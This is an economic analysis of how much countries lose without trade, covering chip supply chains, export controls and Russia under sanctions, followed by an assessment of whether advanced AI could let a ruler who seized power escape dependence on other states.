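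A stockpile can replace imports only for a limited time. Members of the International Energy Agency, a group of mostly rich countries, must hold enough oil to replace at least 90 days of net imports. A stock lasts longer if domestic producers can add to it. A country that uses 100 tonnes of a metal each month and holds 600 tonnes can last six months without imports. If its own mines supply 50 tonnes a month, it can last a year, which may be long enough to open another mine. Stockpiling works well for oil, metals and ammunition, but badly for medicines that expire or electronics that go out of date.

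### The formula for the loss from ending trade

Economists disagree about why countries trade, and their models differ in how firms compete and which of them export. Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that many of these models nevertheless give the same estimate of what a country would lose under autarky:

**Loss of real income = 1 − λ^(1/θ)**

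Here λ is the share of the country's spending that goes on domestic goods, and θ measures how easily buyers replace foreign goods with domestic ones. If θ is 4, a 1 per cent rise in the cost of importing cuts imports by about 4 per cent relative to domestic goods.

The reasoning is easiest to follow in the simplest of the models, in which each country makes its own distinct product:

1. Buyers choose λ by comparing prices. It is proportional to (p/P)^(−θ), where p is the price of home-made goods and P is the average price of everything the country buys.
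2. The country earns its income by selling home-made goods, so its real income is proportional to p/P, and therefore to λ^(−1/θ).
3. Under autarky λ is 1. The country keeps a fraction λ^(1/θ) of its former real income and loses the rest.

If a country spends 90 per cent of its money on its own goods and θ is 4, it would keep 0.9^(1/4), or 97.4 per cent, of its income without trade. The table gives the loss for this case and three others.

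| Share of spending on home-made goods | Imports easy to replace (θ = 4) | Imports hard to replace (θ = 1) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 90% (λ = 0.9), typical of a large economy | 2.6% | 10% |
| 60% (λ = 0.6), typical of a small, open one | 12% | 40% |

Large economies have a high λ because they contain more industries, so a buyer who wants a lorry or a vaccine can often find one made at home. In the United States in 2000, imports were 7 per cent of total spending, including what firms spent on materials and parts. Arkolakis and colleagues calculated that doing without trade would cost the country between 0.7 and 1.4 per cent of its income, using values of θ between 5 and 10, which were usual in research at the time. In *Trade Theory with Numbers* (2013), Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare repeated the calculation with 2008 figures and a θ of 5. The loss was 1.8 per cent for the United States, 1.7 per cent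 for Japan and 8.1 per cent for Hungary.

The value of θ depends on what a country imports and how long buyers have had to adjust. Shoppers can easily switch from foreign shirts to local ones, but an airline that cannot buy foreign jet engines may have no local supplier. Christoph Boehm and two co-authors studied tariff changes between 1995 and 2018 and found that imports responded two to three times as strongly after seven to ten years as in the first year. If a ruler is cut off suddenly, θ is therefore lowest at the start, when he is least secure.

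Whether AI could raise λ or θ is a separate question. Taken at face value, the American figures mean that a ruler of the United States could end all foreign trade at a lower cost than the recession of 2007 to 2009, which cut output by about 4 per cent. That is hard to believe, and economists who use these models have tried to identify what the simple version omits.

### Why estimates with many industries are higher

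The simple formula treats all imports as one product with one value of θ. Suppose instead that a country divides its spending equally between two industries and buys 90 per cent of each from home producers. Foreign goods are easy to replace in one industry (θ = 7) and hard in the other (θ = 1). The average θ is 4, so the simple formula gives a loss of 2.6 per cent. Calculating the loss for each industry separately and combining the results gives 5.8 per cent, most of it from the industry whose imports are hard to replace.

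*Why Trade Matters After All* (Ossa, 2012) covers 252 industries and the world's largest economies. It argues that imports matter little in the average industry, but matter so much in a few that ending all trade would be very costly.

The estimated losses rise further when trade in parts and materials is included. More expensive imported steel raises the cost of domestically made machines, and so of everything made with them. If inputs account for a share α of production costs, the exponent in the one-industry formula becomes 1/(θ(1 − α)). With λ = 0.9, θ = 4 and α = 0.5, the loss doubles to about 5.1 per cent.

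| Version of the model | Average loss from ending trade (Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare) | Average gain from having trade (Ossa) |
|---|---:|---:|
| One industry | 4.4% | 16.5% |
| Many industries | 15.3% | 48.6% |
| Many industries and traded inputs | 27.1% | 55.9% |

The two columns measure the same change in opposite directions, so a country whose income rises by 55.9 per cent when it opens to trade would lose about 36 per cent by closing again. Ossa's figures are still higher, largely because he estimated his own values of θ for narrower industries. In Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare's calculations, the loss rises from 1.8 to about 8 per cent for the United States, and from 7.5 to 32.7 per cent for Belgium even before they add traded inputs.

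The true cost may be higher still because countries need raw materials. Fally and Sayre's *Commodity Trade Matters* (2018) notes that primary commodities make up only about 16 per cent of world trade, but every production process uses them and buyers find them hard to replace. Fally and Sayre conclude that estimates that ignore this greatly understate what countries gain from trade.

The higher estimates are also flawed, because they assume that people spend a fixed share of their income on each kind of good, however expensive it becomes. If a country can't make a good at all, its price rises without limit and so does the estimated loss, even if people could do without it. One of Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare's versions, in which cheaper parts lead more firms to enter the market, produced an infinite loss for every country in their data. They had to replace the true input shares with averages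 to get usable numbers. The models consistently show that small economies lose much more than large ones, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

### One missing part

The formula's main weakness is that it values imports by what buyers pay for them, while a missing part can stop production worth far more than the part. For example, a factory might build 1,000 cars a day, sell them for $30,000 each and need a $20 foreign chip in every one. If the chips stop coming, the country's imports fall by $20,000 a day, and the factory loses $30 million in daily sales.

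Recent chip shortages have put carmakers in a position close to that of a country cut off from trade. In September 2021 the consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the year's chip shortage would cut their output by 7.7 million vehicles and their sales by $210 billion. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, China blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia packaged in China. Many of these chips sell for a few cents. Within weeks Honda had stopped production at a plant in Mexico.

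Firms do find ways round a shortage. General Motors sold some cars without heated seats in 2021 to save chips. Germany also avoided the economic collapse that some industrialists had warned of if it lost Russian gas, which had made up about 55 per cent of its supply. The economist Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues estimated in March 2022 that an immediate end to Russian energy imports would reduce Germany's output by between 0.5 and 3 per cent. Russian pipeline gas stopped arriving later that year, and the German economy shrank by less than 1 per cent in 2023. But Germany managed by using less gas and buying more from Norway and other foreign suppliers, whereas a ruler whom most suppliers refused to sell to could only use less.

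The total value of a country's imports therefore doesn't tell a ruler which of them would halt something he depends on.

### Advanced chips

The chips that train and run large AI systems are the hardest goods to obtain without trade, because no country makes them alone. Nvidia, an American company, designs its chips in the United States with American software. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, mostly on Dutch, American and Japanese machines and with Japanese chemicals. It then packages them with fast memory, most of which comes from South Korea. The table lists the main suppliers at each step and how far Chinese companies had got around the start of 2026.

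| Step | Main suppliers | Chinese replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (German-owned) | Good for older chips, incomplete for the newest |
| Chip design | Nvidia and AMD (US) | Strong: Huawei, Cambricon |
| Wafers and light-sensitive chemicals | Shin-Etsu, Sumco, JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (Japan) | Many wafers, few of the most advanced chemicals |
| Machines that print the circuits | ASML (Netherlands) | Older types only; a prototype of the newest type |
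| Etching, coating and inspection machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Competitive in etching, weak in inspection |
| Manufacturing | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (US) | SMIC, several years behind |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT, behind by at least one generation |

The tightest bottleneck in chipmaking is printing the circuits. ASML is the only company that sells machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light, whose wavelength is short enough to draw the finest circuits in a single pass. The machine makes this light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, and steers it with mirrors that the German firm Zeiss polishes to almost atomic smoothness. Each machine costs roughly $200 million. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell one to China.

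In October 2022 the United States banned the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and many of the machines used to make them. Japan and the Netherlands restricted more machines in 2023, and in December 2024 the United States added high-bandwidth memory to its ban. These controls make China an unusually good test of import substitution, because it also has a huge home market for chips, many trained engineers and a government willing to spend tens of billions of dollars.

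China's greatest success in making advanced chips came from pushing older machines beyond their usual limits. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone whose main chip SMIC had made at the 7-nanometre level, using older machines that print with longer-wavelength light. SMIC split each fine pattern into several coarser ones and printed them in separate passes. Every extra pass takes time and adds a chance of misalignment, so each wafer yields fewer working chips and each chip costs more. In December 2025 the research firm TechInsights found that SMIC had improved this process, but that its circuits were still less dense than those TSMC had been selling since 2020. By then TSMC was starting production of chips two generations newer than those.

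Making enough AI chips is a bigger problem for China than designing them. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports the controls, estimated that Huawei's chips would provide about 4 per cent as much computing power in 2026 as Nvidia's. Both men had a reason to portray the controls as working. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading AI chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as the year before. Huawei does not publish its output, so outsiders cannot easily check how close it came.

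Some of the Chinese chips also contained foreign parts. When TechInsights took apart Huawei's AI processors in 2025, it found circuits from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had obtained the circuits through an intermediary before TSMC noticed, and Chinese firms had bought large amounts of Korean memory before the ban. They also stocked up on chipmaking machines, and China provided more than a third of ASML's revenue in 2024. These purchases gave Chinese manufacturers time, but domestic suppliers have to catch up before the stocks and spare parts run out.

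Reuters reported in December 2025 that a state-backed project in Shenzhen had built a prototype machine that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If they are right, China, the country best placed to replace foreign machines of this kind, will have needed more than a decade to do so after losing access to them.

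Chinese companies have meanwhile smuggled in Nvidia chips and rented computing power abroad. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip a generation behind its best. Chinese officials at first held back purchases, apparently to protect demand for Chinese chips. A government that wants self-sufficiency sometimes has to refuse imports its own companies want.

A cut-off from chips also works slowly, because chips last for years, while oil is used up when it is burned. A ruler who lost access to new chips could keep running the data centres and robots he had, but he would fall behind as they wore out and better ones appeared elsewhere. Which governments could use a cut-off as leverage depends on who controls the steps in the table.

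### Russia since 2022

Russia is the largest recent case of rich countries cutting back trade with a big economy. Because China, India, Turkey and most of the developing world kept trading with it, the case shows how quickly a country can replace its trading partners, not the effects of autarky.

Yalcin and colleagues estimated how much sanctions reduce trade by combining their sanctions database with trade figures up to 2023. They compared actual trade with the predictions of a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the barriers between them. The sanctions of 2022 and 2023 reduced Russia's trade with the countries that imposed them by about 24 per cent, relative to its trade with countries that did not. Complete trade bans in the rest of the database cut trade by about 64 per cent.

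The sanctions on Russia were milder partly because they covered particular goods, and because the governments imposing them took almost a year to reduce their purchases of Russian oil and gas. They also varied greatly in strictness. American and Canadian sanctions had the strongest effects, and Japanese and British ones the weakest. Inside the EU, which has a common sanctions policy, Sweden, Czechia and Poland cut their trade with Russia the most, while Malta's trade with Russia rose relative to what the model predicted.

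Russia's trade with India, China and Turkey grew by more than the loss of other markets could explain. Yalcin and colleagues conclude that trading with Russia had become cheaper or easier for these three countries. Their estimates imply extra trade of about 22 per cent for Turkey, 40 per cent for China and 140 per cent for India. They are more confident in the ranking than in the exact figures, which would change if they made separate estimates for other countries too. They suspect that the three governments helped deliberately, though this cannot be established from trade figures.

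They also suggest that these cheaper connections may have fully offset Russia's losses, or even left it better off. They did not calculate this, and it seems unlikely. Russia could have built closer trade with India before 2022 but mostly chose to sell to Europe, presumably because Europe offered better terms. The data also end before American threats against foreign banks disrupted Russian payments in 2024.

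By 2026 the Russian economy was barely growing. It shrank by 0.2 per cent in the first quarter compared with a year earlier, the first such fall in three years, then grew by 1.3 per cent in the second and 1 per cent in the third. Hürriyet Daily News' *Russian economy growth slows to 1 percent in third quarter* (2026) explains that military spending first raised growth and then slowed it through inflation, a shortage of workers outside the arms industry and a slump in private investment. Sanctions and Russia's own measures against foreign firms also discouraged investment.

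Vladimir Putin told an investment forum on 1 December that Russia's output had risen 0.8 per cent over the first nine months of the year and that unemployment was only 2.2 per cent, according to Xinhua's *Russia's GDP grows 0.8 pct in first 9 months of 2026* (2026). The economy ministry's estimate of growth over the same period was lower, at 0.6 per cent. Putin presented his figures as balanced development despite sanctions, but such low unemployment in a barely growing economy may also mean that employers have run out of people to hire.

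Growth in the third quarter came from restaurant and canteen sales, which rose 5.2 per cent, retail sales, up 4.2 per cent, and manufacturing, up 2.5 per cent, according to Vedomosti's *Потребительский спрос стал драйвером экономического роста в III квартале* (2026). Mining, which includes oil and gas, fell 2.7 per cent and farming 3.9 per cent. Nabiullina, the central bank's governor, expected growth of no more than 1 per cent for the year and mentioned drone damage to production. Analysts at the broker BCS put underlying inflation at 5 to 6 per cent, against a target of 4, and expected the central bank's interest rate to stay at 14 per cent, according to sia.ru's *Рост на 1% вопреки прогнозам* (2026).

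All these figures come from Russian officials or analysts working in Russia, and they cannot separate the cost of the sanctions from the cost of the war, but they do show that the economy has not collapsed. After nearly five years, Russia's economy is struggling to grow, but the government can still pay for its army and consumers are spending more than before. That is discouraging for foreign governments hoping that lost trade would unseat a ruler, though few countries have as much oil, gas and grain to sell.

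### Which countries lose most

*Economic Insecurity* (Bernstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), a study from Germany's Kiel Institute, used trade data going back to 1920 to measure the share of many countries' trade that sanctions covered. It found that sanctions on imports or exports worth 1 per cent of a country's output reduced that output by about 0.3 percentage points over five years and raised unemployment by 0.1 percentage points.

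This is close to what the simple formula gives. When a country imports little, its loss from autarky is roughly its import share divided by θ, so if θ is 4, it would lose 0.25 per cent of its income for every 1 per cent of its spending that went on imports. The two methods have little in common, so their agreement is more reassuring, though sanctioned countries, unlike countries under autarky, usually find another trading partner.

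Losses vary widely between countries. According to the Kiel Institute's *Effectiveness of sanctions* (2025), sanctions on trade worth 1 per cent of output can cost island states and poor countries up to 5 percentage points, more than 15 times the average. These countries import much of what they need and often export only a few products. Canada and Mexico are much richer but are also exposed because they sell so much to the United States.

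Countries that export mainly raw materials are vulnerable too. The institute reports that when the share of commodities in a country's exports is 10 percentage points higher, its losses under sanctions are three to four times the average. Moritz Schularick, the institute's president and a co-author of the study, argues that this applies to Russia and that stricter enforcement of the bans on its oil and gas would do far more damage. Commodity exporters do have some protection, because it is easier to find a new buyer for a tanker of oil than for a specialised machine.

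Schularick thinks sanctions seriously harm a diversified industrial country only if they block trade worth about 10 per cent of its output. That is about a third of such a country's foreign trade, and few coalitions have ever blocked so much. Even then, the average effect would be only about 3 points of output over five years. The effect would be larger if the damage grew faster than the trade lost, as would happen if the blocked goods included parts that factories could not replace.

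Financial sanctions can do more damage. The institute puts the possible loss from frozen assets or exclusion from payment systems at up to 10 percentage points of output. It gives the example of Iran, whose economy shrank by about 20 per cent in the three years after the United States acted against its banks in 2012, though the EU's oil embargo also contributed. The countries most exposed are rich ones with large banking industries, such as Singapore, Switzerland, Britain, Luxembourg and Ireland, because much of their wealth comes from handling foreigners' money.

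## Whether AI would make a ruler less dependent on other states

Russia has held out against sanctions partly because other countries still want its oil, gas and grain. A ruler with advanced AI might hold out for different reasons. He might need less foreign money because he had fewer supporters to reward, or he might make at home what foreigners refused to sell him. His economy might also grow so much faster than other countries' economies that their sanctions stopped mattering. No ruler has been in any of these positions, so the evidence comes from older kinds of automation, economic models and reasoning.

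### Fewer supporters to pay

Most research on how sanctions unseat rulers is about patronage. Combined with the idea that AI could replace a ruler's supporters, it suggests this argument:

1. Sanctions endanger a ruler mainly by cutting the income he uses to reward supporters and pay his forces.
2. AI and robots would leave him with far fewer supporters and soldiers to pay.
3. He could keep the AI and robots running under sanctions.
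4. Sanctions would therefore endanger him less than they endanger other rulers.

This is an inference that no researcher has tested.

A hypothetical ruler earns $10 billion of foreign currency a year and spends $5 billion of it on his supporters, $2 billion on weapons, and $3 billion on food, fuel and medicine for everyone else. Sanctions then halve his income. If he keeps spending $2 billion on weapons and cuts ordinary imports to $1 billion, he has $2 billion left for supporters who are used to $5 billion, and some of them may start looking for another leader.

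Now suppose he has an automated army. He spends $1 billion on supporters, $3 billion on chips and parts for his machines, and $3 billion on ordinary imports for everyone else. When sanctions reduce his income to $5 billion, he can still pay for his supporters and machines in full by cutting ordinary imports to $1 billion. The population is as badly off as in the earlier example, but nobody whose loyalty he needs has lost anything.

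The example assumes that he can find sellers. If foreign governments stopped their firms from supplying chips and parts, he could not use the $3 billion set aside for his machines. An export ban could hurt him more than losing half his income.

He would also still need people to repair the robots, run the power stations and keep the data centres working, at least until machines can do that too. An army can lose a hundred officers without collapsing, but there may be only a few hundred people who can maintain the systems that keep him in power, and any of them could do great harm by leaving. He could afford to pay so few people extravagantly even under sanctions, so foreign governments might influence them more by offering asylum, or by threatening to bar them from travelling or keeping money abroad, than by reducing the country's export income.

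The argument is weakest just after a coup, because a usurper needs time to replace the generals and ministers who helped him. The exception is a coup carried out mostly by machines.

### What automated forces would need from abroad

Besides chips, a robot army would need sensors, batteries and electric motors, and the strongest motors contain magnets that come mostly from China. Robots also wear out. Suppose a ruler has 100,000 robots of evenly spread ages, and each lasts five years. If he cannot replace them, he loses 20,000 a year and has 60,000 left after two years.

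The ruler could slow the loss of working robots by stripping broken ones for parts, or delay it by stocking up before the coup. Automated factories would run short of machine tools and spare parts just as gradually. Foreign governments could act much faster if his AI systems ran on computers in their countries, because they could order the owners to cut off his access.

If the inference about patronage is right, frozen reserves and lost export income would matter less to such a ruler, and refusals to sell him particular goods would matter more. Only a handful of countries make the most important of those goods. They could agree on a refusal more easily than the dozens of countries that might buy his oil, but any one of them could undo it by selling to him.

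### Copying foreign technology with AI labour

A ruler who cannot buy parts could try to make them. The case for thinking that AI would help him runs as follows:

1. Countries that cannot make a foreign product mostly lack the knowledge and the skilled people.
2. AI could supply both in very large quantities.
3. The ruler could find the materials and machines at home, and build the factories before his stocks ran out.

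The first step has some precedent. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technologies that other countries had invented, and copying is usually easier than inventing. If factories could switch quickly to making whatever was missing, θ in the trade-loss formula would be higher, and the loss from doing without trade would be smaller.

But design is only part of the work. Suppose a country would need ten years to copy an advanced machine: four for the design, three to build the plant and three for trial production. If AI made the design work ten times as fast and halved the time for trial production, the project would still take 4.9 years. Even if the design took no time, the project would take 4.5 years.

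Chip plants and data centres are slow to build at present. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Tobias Sytsma, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, uses estimates of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip plant and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. A ruler could probably build faster if he could ignore planning rules and had robots working day and night, but he would first need to obtain the robots.

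Materials are another limit. AI could help a country find ore, recycle metal or design products that use less of a scarce input, but a country with no cobalt would still have to import it or do without. A ruler might also have to replace a whole chain of foreign firms that make an industry's production machinery, as in chipmaking.

Some of the knowledge is also hard to copy or steal because nobody has written it down. Engineers learn by practice how to polish a mirror for a chipmaking machine or why a production line has started turning out faulty wafers. Economists call this tacit knowledge. AI may be able to spread it by learning from records of what experienced workers do. The World Trade Organization's *World Trade Report 2025* describes a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues in which customer-support workers with an AI assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on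 average. Less experienced workers improved in both speed and quality. Unlike customer support, though, precision manufacturing does not produce a written record of nearly everything a good worker does. In another experiment that the WTO cites, management consultants using GPT-4 did better on simple tasks but worse on complex tasks beyond its abilities.

China shows how far today's AI is from removing these limits. It has some of the world's best AI systems and engineers, yet it is probably still years from making chips with its own extreme ultraviolet machines. This is little evidence of what much stronger AI could do, but it does suggest that a ruler with fewer engineers and factories than China would depend on other states for a long time.

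AI labour runs on chips, so a ruler who cannot get enough chips also has less AI labour to work out how to make them. He would do best to start that work while foreigners are still selling him chips.

### What automation has done to trade so far

If automation made countries self-sufficient, trade should have fallen in the industries that adopted robots. Many economists expected something like this, because a rich country that can use robots has less reason to buy from low-wage countries. *Robots, Tasks and Trade* (Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers, 2018), a World Bank working paper, compared industries in many countries over about two decades.

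In theory, robots have two opposing effects on how much rich countries import from poorer ones. They lower production costs in rich countries, so firms there can make some goods that they used to import. But lower costs also let those firms sell more, so they need more parts, some of which come from poorer countries. Only data can show which effect is larger.

Growing trade might push firms to automate, so a simple comparison of robot use and trade could confuse cause and effect. Artuc and colleagues therefore also made the comparison using only the variation in robot use that they could predict from three things: a country's earlier wage level, the share of an industry's workers in jobs that robots could do, and the number of robots worldwide. In this comparison, 10 per cent more robots per worker in rich countries was associated with 6.1 per cent more imports from poorer countries in the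 same industry and 11.8 per cent more exports to them.

An industry that imported and exported $100 million each would thus import about $106 million and export about $112 million. The surplus of foreign currency would help a ruler, but the industry would also buy more from abroad. Most of the extra imports were parts and components, and a factory can stop without them. The journal version, *Robots, tasks, and trade* (Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers, 2023), finds effects in the same direction.

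These countries traded because it was profitable and nobody stopped them. Their experience shows that automation alone does not lead firms to stop importing, so a ruler who wanted self-sufficiency would have to force it on them at some economic cost. It leaves open whether an automated economy could manage without trade if it had to.

WTO economists project that by 2040 AI could make world trade 34 to 37 per cent higher than it would otherwise be, and world output 12 to 13 per cent higher (Bacchetta, Bekkers and colleagues, *Harnessing AI for inclusive growth*, 2025). On these figures, the ratio of trade to output would be about a fifth higher than without AI, and the average country would depend more on trade.

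*Through the looking glass* (Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues, 2025) describes the model behind these projections. In the model, AI raises productivity by taking over some of workers' tasks, and lowers the cost of trading by helping firms with translation, customs paperwork, logistics and contracts. A few regions produce most AI services and sell them to the rest of the world. The model projects that trade in services that firms can deliver online will grow most, by up to 42 per cent.

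These results depend heavily on the assumptions. In 2024 the WTO projected that AI would raise trade by only 14 per cent, using a model with larger productivity gains but fewer ways for AI to affect trade. The newer model also does not account for a ruler who wants to trade less or governments that refuse to trade with him. The WTO warns that AI could encourage rich countries to bring some service work home.

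Building AI already requires a lot of trade. The WTO estimated that trade in goods that AI needs, including raw materials, chips and other components, came to $2.3 trillion in 2023, though many of those goods also have other uses.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) makes the most ambitious argument, that a country with powerful AI could become so much richer than all others that it would no longer need them. Davidson calls the essay speculative and its conclusions "lightly held".

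Economies now grow at roughly steady rates. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at 2 per cent a year, it will still be eight times as large in a century. Davidson thinks this could change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots that can do both mental and physical work. A country could then use its output to build chips and robots, which would serve as extra workers and produce more output for building still more of them. Growth would get faster as the economy got larger.

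He illustrates this with a formula:

**Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)**

Y0 is a country's output at the start, Y(t) is its output after t years, and k is a number that sets how strongly size speeds up growth. The economy's growth rate is k times its current output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. The formula gives infinite output when kY0t reaches 1, so it can only describe a period of acceleration before something else, such as a shortage of energy or materials, limits growth.

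Davidson treats a trading bloc as a single economy because countries that trade with one another grow together. If the formula applied to each country separately, the largest would outgrow all the others. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the other three quarters formed one bloc, that bloc would outgrow the United States. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

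Davidson thinks that a country could reach that threshold through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a comparable rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. He notes that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

A ruler below the threshold would need partners, and they would have reason to distrust him. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them exclude the other 49 and outgrow them, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Governments that foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments might reassure them, though a ruler who had broken his own country's constitution would be harder to believe than most.

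Davidson accepts that no country is self-sufficient, and that the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make advanced chips alone. But he argues that the loss of output might be temporary. If the United States had more than half of world output and suddenly stopped trading, output might fall to a third of its previous level everywhere, and the United States would still have more than half. It might also cut its ties gradually, so that its economy kept growing but more slowly than it otherwise would. Or it could threaten to stop trading to get a deal that let it pull ahead. An economy that doubled every year would soon recover from such a setback.

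### What an embargo would do to the leader

In his reply, Davidson considers a country that chooses to stop trading. A usurper might instead face an embargo from countries that still trade with one another. In an illustration of Davidson's formula using numbers invented for this report, the leader's bloc starts with an output of 60, all other countries together have 40, and k is 0.001.

| What happens at the start | Starting output (leader / others) | Output after 15 years (leader / others) |
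|---|---:|---:|
| Neither side loses output | 60 / 40 | 600 / 100 |
| An embargo cuts only the leader's output | 20 / 40 | 29 / 100 |
| The others lose a quarter of theirs too | 20 / 30 | 29 / 55 |
| Both sides fall to a third | 20 / 13 | 29 / 17 |

Without an embargo, the leader's output grows from 1.5 times the others' to six times in 15 years. If an embargo cuts the leader's output from 60 to 20 and doesn't reduce the others', the leader ends up with less than a third of their output. The others would also lose trade, so this is their best case. The leader still falls behind if the others lose a quarter of their output. If both sides lose two thirds, the leader reaches six times the others' output, but it takes 45 years.

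The embargo reverses the outcome only if it leaves the leader's economy smaller than the others' combined. If the other states lost nothing, it would have to cut the leader's output by more than a third. Most estimates of what the United States would lose by ending all trade are far lower, though they are a poor guide to the first months after a sudden break. To do that much damage, an embargo would probably have to cut off something much of the economy depends on, such as chips.

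It could also work by slowing growth. Suppose the leader kept its full output of 60 but could not buy the best chips, so its k fell to 0.0005. After 15 years its output would be 109 and the others' 100, but after 20 years the others would be ahead by 200 to 150. On these numbers, a lasting loss of growth would let the others overtake the leader, which a modest loss of output could not do.

The example assumes that the leader has to regrow lost output at the slow pace of a small economy, but Davidson expects a country to recover faster once it has found replacements for what it used to buy. The example also favours the other countries by assuming that they trade as one bloc. If they split into two groups of 20 that did not trade with each other, each would have 29 after 15 years, the same as the leader under embargo.

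### Whether other countries would catch up

Davidson is less worried about self-sufficiency than about other countries copying the leading country's technology. The leader has to invent it, while others can buy a robot, take it apart and learn how it works. Just by announcing o1, an early model that worked through problems at length before answering, OpenAI made it easier for others to build something similar. Customers who buy access to an AI system can also train their own systems on its answers.

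He expects a lot of copying by default because AI companies would want to sell abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI would earn most by running them. In his example, AI systems show German workers how to build robots in existing German factories. The new robots, and the factories they went on to build, would be in Germany, where the government could tax them.

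A government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to ban many of these sales and accept lower output at home. Davidson doubts that the United States would do this as it is now, since American companies would compete to sell and many citizens would dislike impoverishing other democracies. He thinks a small group that had staged a coup might impose such a ban. The group would want power, and it could use obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy, so nobody at home could easily stop it.

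To stop other countries from copying his technology, a ruler who seized power with AI would have to cut some of the same ties that an embargo would cut. If he kept those ties to grow his economy faster, foreigners would learn from him and could still withhold what he needed.

A critic who answered Davidson online thought that copying would matter much less, because people take months or years to work out how a foreign product works, and by then an economy developing technology a hundred times faster than today would have made it obsolete. The critic thought even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the world, provided that nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo. The critic was unsure how well an embargo would work, since that would depend on how much industry and raw material the country needed to start an economy of robots. Davidson answered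 that other countries would have strong AI of their own to help them copy, and that firms such as ASML could demand a large share of the profits or work with a rival.

The speed of growth matters because embargoes take time to organise. Davidson imagines a company with $1 trillion of factories and robots, while the rest of the world has $400 trillion of physical capital. If the company's machines could double their number every month, it would overtake the rest of the world in nine months. If they doubled once a year, his earlier estimate for the period just after AGI, it would need almost nine years. He now thinks faster doubling is more plausible. Foreign governments could impose, evade and renegotiate an embargo several times in nine years, but they might not even agree on one in nine months.

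### RAND's simulations of a lasting lead

Sytsma modelled two competing blocs to work out when an early lead in AI would last. He tracked the gaps between them in AI quality, AI use and hardware. In the model, forces such as copying and the wearing out of old hardware close the gaps. Other forces widen them, because better AI leads to wider use, which teaches developers how to improve the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

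He ran the model 4,000 times with different assumptions and gave the leader a head start of three months to two years. In about 20 per cent of the runs the follower caught up. In about half, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the gap grew slowly, and after 20 years the leader was about 30 per cent richer on average.

Self-improving AI was the main cause of the 100-fold gaps, and was present in 96 per cent of the runs that produced one. Sytsma drew his assumptions at random from wide ranges, so these percentages are not forecasts. The values for self-improvement ranged from −0.3 to 0.5, and any value above zero meant that a lead in AI quality helped to produce a larger one. About five eighths of the runs therefore assumed self-improving AI. Judging from that range, around three quarters of those runs ended in a 100-fold gap, compared with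 about one in twenty of the others.

He also tested two responses the follower could make once the leader was already five times as rich. One was to restrict the leader's supply of chips, hardware and infrastructure, which resembles strict export controls. The other was to keep the leader's AI out of third countries' markets. The table gives the share of 100-fold gaps that each response prevented.

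| Response | With self-improving AI | Without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strong limits on chips and hardware | 12% | 93% |
| Medium limits on chips and hardware | 6% | 68% |
| Strong limits on access to other markets | 1% | 19% |

The figures without self-improving AI come from only about 80 runs, but the difference is large. Restrictions on hardware work when the leader's advantage comes from reinvesting its income in hardware, and they mostly fail once its AI improves itself. Acting earlier helped, especially against self-improving AI, where strong early limits on hardware prevented about a quarter of the extreme gaps.

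The results support acting early against a ruler who leads in AI. They do not measure what an embargo would achieve or how much either side would lose without imports, because Sytsma left trade in goods and services out of the model. He also assumed that AI could do all human work and that its owners could control it reliably. A ruler who had just seized power would have particular reason to worry about that control, because he would depend on AI systems for his own safety.

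### How far AI is from such effects

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. One reason is that the slowest part of production limits output. In the earlier example of a country copying a machine, completing the design instantly still left four and a half years of work. Similarly, growth in an economy full of AI researchers could be held back by the time needed to build power lines, open mines and run experiments.

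Published estimates of the productivity gains from the kind of AI that firms already use are modest. The WTO cites work by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimating that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points to annual productivity growth, and a median estimate of 0.68 points by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Over 15 years these would raise output by about 1 per cent and 11 per cent, compared with a tenfold rise for the leader in the invented example. Aghion and Bunel noted that their figure might be too low because it left out AI's effect on new ideas. Neither estimate covers an economy in which AI and robots can do nearly all work, so neither refutes Davidson, but both show how much would have to change before his argument applied.

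In late 2026 AI is still far from freeing a ruler from dependence on other states. AI systems write much of the code at leading AI companies and do a growing part of their research, but people still set the priorities. Robots cannot replace an army, a mine's workforce or a building crew. Economists often define explosive growth as 30 per cent a year, and no large economy is near that rate. A ruler who seized power now would still have to pay soldiers and officials and import most of his equipment. Software may improve faster than robots, in which case he could replace many of his officials but would still need human soldiers and foreign machines.

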